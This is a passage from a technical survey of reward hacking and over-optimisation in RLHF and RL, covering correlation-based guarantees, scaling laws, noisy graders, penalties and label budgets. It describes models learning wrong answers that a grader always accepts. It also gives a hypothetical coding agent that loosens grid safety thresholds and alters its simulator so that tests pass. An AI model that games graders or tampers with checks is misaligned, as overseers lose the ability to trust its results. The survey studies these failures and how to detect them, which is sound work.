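A partial check of the second condition needs only one expert answer per case. Experts answer 100 random cases, and the developer checks whether the student model gives each of those answers to at least some patients. If it does, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of cases need an answer the model never gives. Rare emergencies may fall within that 3 per cent, so it makes sense to check them separately. The developer can also train one adapter on the code alone and another with access to the patient's record, then compare them on expert labels kept out of training. If the second does clearly better, the code probably leaves out useful information from the record.

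A quick test for PBRR is to have people compare about 100 random pairs of runs and check how often the hand-written reward ranks each pair the same way. If the rankings match about half the time, the reward probably contains little useful information, and learning from scratch may be better. High agreement is less informative, because the reward for average speed could rank ordinary driving correctly and still be higher for blocking the slip road.

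It is harder to notice when the hand-written reward undervalues the best behaviour, because the policy stops changing and people prefer it to the reference policy whether it is optimal or stuck on option B. To check for this, the developer can set aside some comparisons for varied runs that score badly on the hand-written reward. If one in 20 of these runs is better than the current policy, 59 comparisons have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one better run.

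PBRR can still work when the hand-written reward undervalues good behaviour. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the reward to penalise visits to a third of the tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best policy, though it needed more preferences. Its performance in the tomato task fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the labels, so that, for example, a pair previously labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

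These checks apply to the policies the developer has trained so far. In the insulin task, a new policy trained on the repaired reward did well at first, but its true return fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

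## What happens when a policy is optimised against the proxy

The insulin policy whose true return fell after longer training is an example of over-optimisation. Optimising a proxy raises the true reward up to a point, after which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. This can happen because the correlation between the two describes a particular population of cases, and the policy determines which cases occur. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training a language model changes its answers, and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

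A fall in the correlation isn't always harmful. Suppose that the proxy scores and true rewards of a language model's answers are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. If the developer keeps only the 1 per cent of answers with the highest proxy scores, their average true reward is 2.1 standard deviations above the overall average. The correlation among them is only 0.38, because their proxy scores are nearly equal and most of the remaining variation in true reward is unrelated to the proxy. The policy has improved, but the share of labels that a control variate can save has dropped from 64 to 15 per cent.

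Optimisation can do harm when it makes initially rare answers common. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 has a proxy score 5 standard deviations above average and a true reward 5 standard deviations below average. The correlation between proxy and true reward would still be about 0.80, and a sample of 100 paired observations would have only a 1 per cent chance of including such an answer. But a policy that learns to give only these answers raises the average proxy score by 5 standard deviations and lowers the average true reward by the same amount.

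### A guarantee based on the correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is any reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no practical proxy is.

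This definition leads to a lower limit on the true reward of a new policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × remainder

Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Averaging over the cases that the new policy visits and rearranging gives

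true gain = (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × average remainder) / r

The designer can measure the proxy gain but not the average remainder. However, the remainder can become large on average only if the new policy visits different cases. Let w be the number of times as often the new policy visits a case as the base policy does. The average remainder under the new policy equals the base policy's average of (w − 1) × remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w − 1 times that of the remainder, which is 1. The mean square of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the policies, χ², so

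true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the formula guarantees a gain in true reward only if the proxy rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

Optimising a policy against the proxy can raise the proxy without raising the true reward. Suppose the base policy's answers are sound (+1) or unsound (−1) and confident (+1) or hesitant (−1), with all four combinations equally common. The true reward is soundness, and the proxy is 0.8 × soundness + 0.6 × confidence. A policy that gives only confident answers, without making them sounder, doubles the probability of each confident answer (w = 2) and never gives hesitant ones (w = 0), so its χ² divergence from the base policy is 1. The proxy rises by 0.6 and the true reward doesn't change. A policy that gives only sound answers, with confidence unchanged, also has χ² = 1, but it raises the proxy by 0.8 and the true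 reward by 1.

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which also limits the true gain the formula can guarantee. The table uses χ² = 1, and both columns grow in proportion to √χ².

| Correlation r | Proxy gain needed before any guarantee | Largest true gain the formula can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

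For a policy that gives only the one-in-10,000 answers, χ² is 9,999. A guarantee would require the proxy to rise by about 60 standard deviations. It rises by 5, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee.

The formula has two practical weaknesses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet the formula never guarantees a gain. The designer also has to estimate r, and the estimate can be far too high if the sample misses a rare disaster. If the true reward of the one-in-10,000 answers is 500 standard deviations below average instead of 5, the actual correlation is only 0.11, but a sample of 100 that contains no such answer will give an estimate of about 0.8.

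### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Based on the formula, one could maximise the proxy minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w under the new policy. They usually compute it from action probabilities.

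KL divergence grows more slowly than √χ² as a policy's behaviour becomes more unusual. For a policy that gives only answers the reference policy would give one time in 10,000, KL divergence is 9.2 and √χ² is 100. If those answers were 100 times rarer, KL divergence would rise to 13.8 and √χ² to 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend applying the penalty to the occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the base policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of taking an action that leads to a trap. Doubling this chance gives a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.0004 per step, but raises the chance of falling into the trap within 1,000 steps from 63 to 86 per cent. An insulin policy that gives slightly lower doses can also stay close to the base policy in its actions while the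 patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that no penalty in a broad class based only on action probabilities can rule this out. For a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

The experiments used the four simulated tasks on which PBRR was later tested, plus a language-model task in which a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. To estimate χ², the algorithm trained a classifier to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

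| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
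| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty gave a worse result than the base policy. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent. In the tomato task it did better than training on the true reward, which had therefore probably not found the best policy.

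The advantage over KL divergence for the language model was small compared with the variation between runs. The results also depended on what the penalty covered. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone barely improved on the base policy. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, so a designer would need labels to make that choice, although χ² and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths.

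### The shape of over-optimisation

The standard measurements of how true reward changes during optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

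With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The first formula passed a demanding test. The researchers chose it from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85 per cent of the peak gain, while stopping at twice the peak distance keeps 61 per cent. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

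Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a one-point rise in the proxy brings an average rise of ρ² points in the true reward, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.64 points, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn to favour longer answers because longer answers were better in its training data. They report that, in other experiments at OpenAI, optimised models gave very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

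More labels raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times gave no improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. These methods therefore overoptimise too, even though they don't use a separate reward model.

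### How far a given number of labels can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a developer collects M comparisons before training. If K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, they prove that

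true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Some sets of comparisons come within a constant factor of this limit. Optimising further helps only until K reaches roughly log(pM), and ten times as many labels justify only 2.3 more units of divergence. With p = 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by 9 per cent.

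The logarithm appears because optimisation amounts to picking the best of the answers that the labels cover. The expected maximum of m normally distributed values grows only as √(2 log m), so each further improvement requires many more answers.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak true gain from best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers, and from a reweighting of the same answers that approximates reinforcement learning. The peak gain was nearly linear in √log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A linear fit in log M was almost as good for the smallest proxy, but less good for the larger ones.

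Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. No people supplied labels. The researchers also didn't train a policy, so they didn't test answers that the starting model would almost never write. They found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer would have to pay to observe.

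### Graders that make mistakes

The automatic check that supplied the trusted reward for ABC-Align's school mathematics is also a proxy. Such a grader may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a wrong one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat these mistakes as random. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, b the share of correct answers that it rejects, and f its verdict, 1 or 0. An unbiased reward is then

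(f − a)/(1 − a − b)

which extends the correction for random reversals to graders with two different error rates. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Cai and colleagues also propose a second correction, which needs only b and gives updates that point in the right direction on average. Both improved training with GRPO under artificial and real grader errors, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

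Random errors are less dangerous than a type of wrong answer that the grader always accepts. With random errors, even without a correction, correct answers in this example earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the model still learns to prefer correct answers. But a wrong answer that is always accepted earns 1.29 every time under the corrected reward, more than the average of 1 for a correct answer. The model will learn to give it, and as it does so, the error rate a will rise above 0.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy graders, cites recent work on both random errors and models that game their graders.

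A few human checks can reveal the change. If half of all answers are correct at first, about 11 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. If exploits then grow to 20 per cent of all answers and correct ones fall to 40 per cent, the grader's pass rate rises from 45 to 56 per cent. This looks like progress, but 43 per cent of accepted answers are now wrong. Checking 50 random accepted answers would make this obvious.

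### An argument that fixed objectives lead to catastrophe

The failures so far are harmful but recoverable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent turns them into catastrophes. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

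The argument compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random does little harm, because causing a blackout takes skill. A very capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably disastrous for people. The designer must therefore supply enough information to distinguish the intended objective from an arbitrary one. Marklund and colleagues prove that keeping the average true reward above a safety threshold v requires at least

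(1/q) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is roughly what the agent would earn by pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for its variability. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried is at most q, averaged over the environments it might face.

With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If q is one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons. The factor 1/q arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify safe ones for every contingency.

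The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful because it prevents the agent from generalising. For example, an agent that learned that one blackout is bad would learn nothing about other blackouts.

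Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all members of a group have the same reward. The factor q now refers to reaching any member of a group. They argue that q stays small if all members of a group are possible in the same environments. But if a group is broad, such as all outcomes in which the grid runs safely, almost every environment may allow at least one of its outcomes. In that case q is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 4 bits, which is no obstacle. Whether the argument applies to real systems depends largely on how well human preferences generalise across such groups.

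The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, even very little information can make some proxy useful if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to harmless behaviour. It leaves open what happens if the designer keeps updating the objective during training or use. It acknowledges that today's systems, which usually stop learning before deployment, don't explicitly optimise an objective afterwards.

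### Staying close, stopping early and combining models

Penalising a policy for moving away from the reference policy needs no new labels during training, but it also discourages good behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference policy, but not the gold reward. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

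Early stopping requires observing true rewards to find where they peak. Observing 100 true rewards at each of ten checkpoints, or 1,000 in total, is enough to reliably detect a fall of about 0.4 standard deviations between two checkpoints.

An ensemble of reward models, like the plant-watering robot's, takes more computing time but no extra labels. It helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of m models has an error variance of c + (1 − c)/m. With c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues which found, according to its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

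### Old labels and fresh ones

None of these remedies shows how much true reward the current policy earns. The corrected estimate can do so, but only if the paired observations represent the current policy. Suppose the developer keeps the old pairs and collects unlimited proxy scores under the new policy. The estimate's expected value is then

old true reward + λ × (new proxy − old proxy)

where each term is a mean under the old or new policy. Its error is λ times the rise in the proxy, minus the rise in the true reward. With λ = 1, this is exactly the gap that over-optimisation opens. If the proxy has risen by 1 and the true reward has fallen by 0.5, the estimate shows an improvement of 1 and is wrong by 1.5, however many old pairs there are. With fresh pairs, the estimate is unbiased again, even if the proxy has become useless.

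Language-model developers often have only old pairs, because they usually collect comparisons before reinforcement learning changes the model, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In principle, a developer can reweight old labels by w, as HyPeR and DIPO do. But m reweighted labels are only about as informative as m/(1 + χ²) fresh ones, so the divergence that weakens the guarantee from the correlation also reduces the effective number of labels. For best-of-n sampling, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1).

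| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Fresh labels that 100,000 old ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 44,000 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 200 |

The total number of fresh labels needed depends on how often the developer collects them. Estimating the current policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations takes 400 labels without a side signal and 144 with one whose correlation with the reward is 0.8. Repeating the estimate after each of 50 updates takes 20,000 labels without the signal and 7,200 with it. If selection has reduced the correlation to 0.38, as in the example of the top 1 per cent, it takes about 17,000 with the signal.

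Fresh labels can also be used to retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true gain. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, two rounds give 69 per cent more gain and ten rounds 230 per cent more. If each round needs as many labels as the first, two rounds need twice as many labels in total and ten rounds need ten times as many. Ten rounds still compare well with collecting ten times as many labels in advance, which adds 9 per cent, although the two figures come from different models of the problem.

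The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the policy keeps moving away from its starting point at the same rate. The benefit may be smaller in practice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but that successive rounds bring smaller gains. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model scored new answers during training. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but when the proxy was trained only on the numerical scores, the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that also learnt from the expert's written comments was much more robust, so the number of new labels a developer needs also depends on how much information each label contains.
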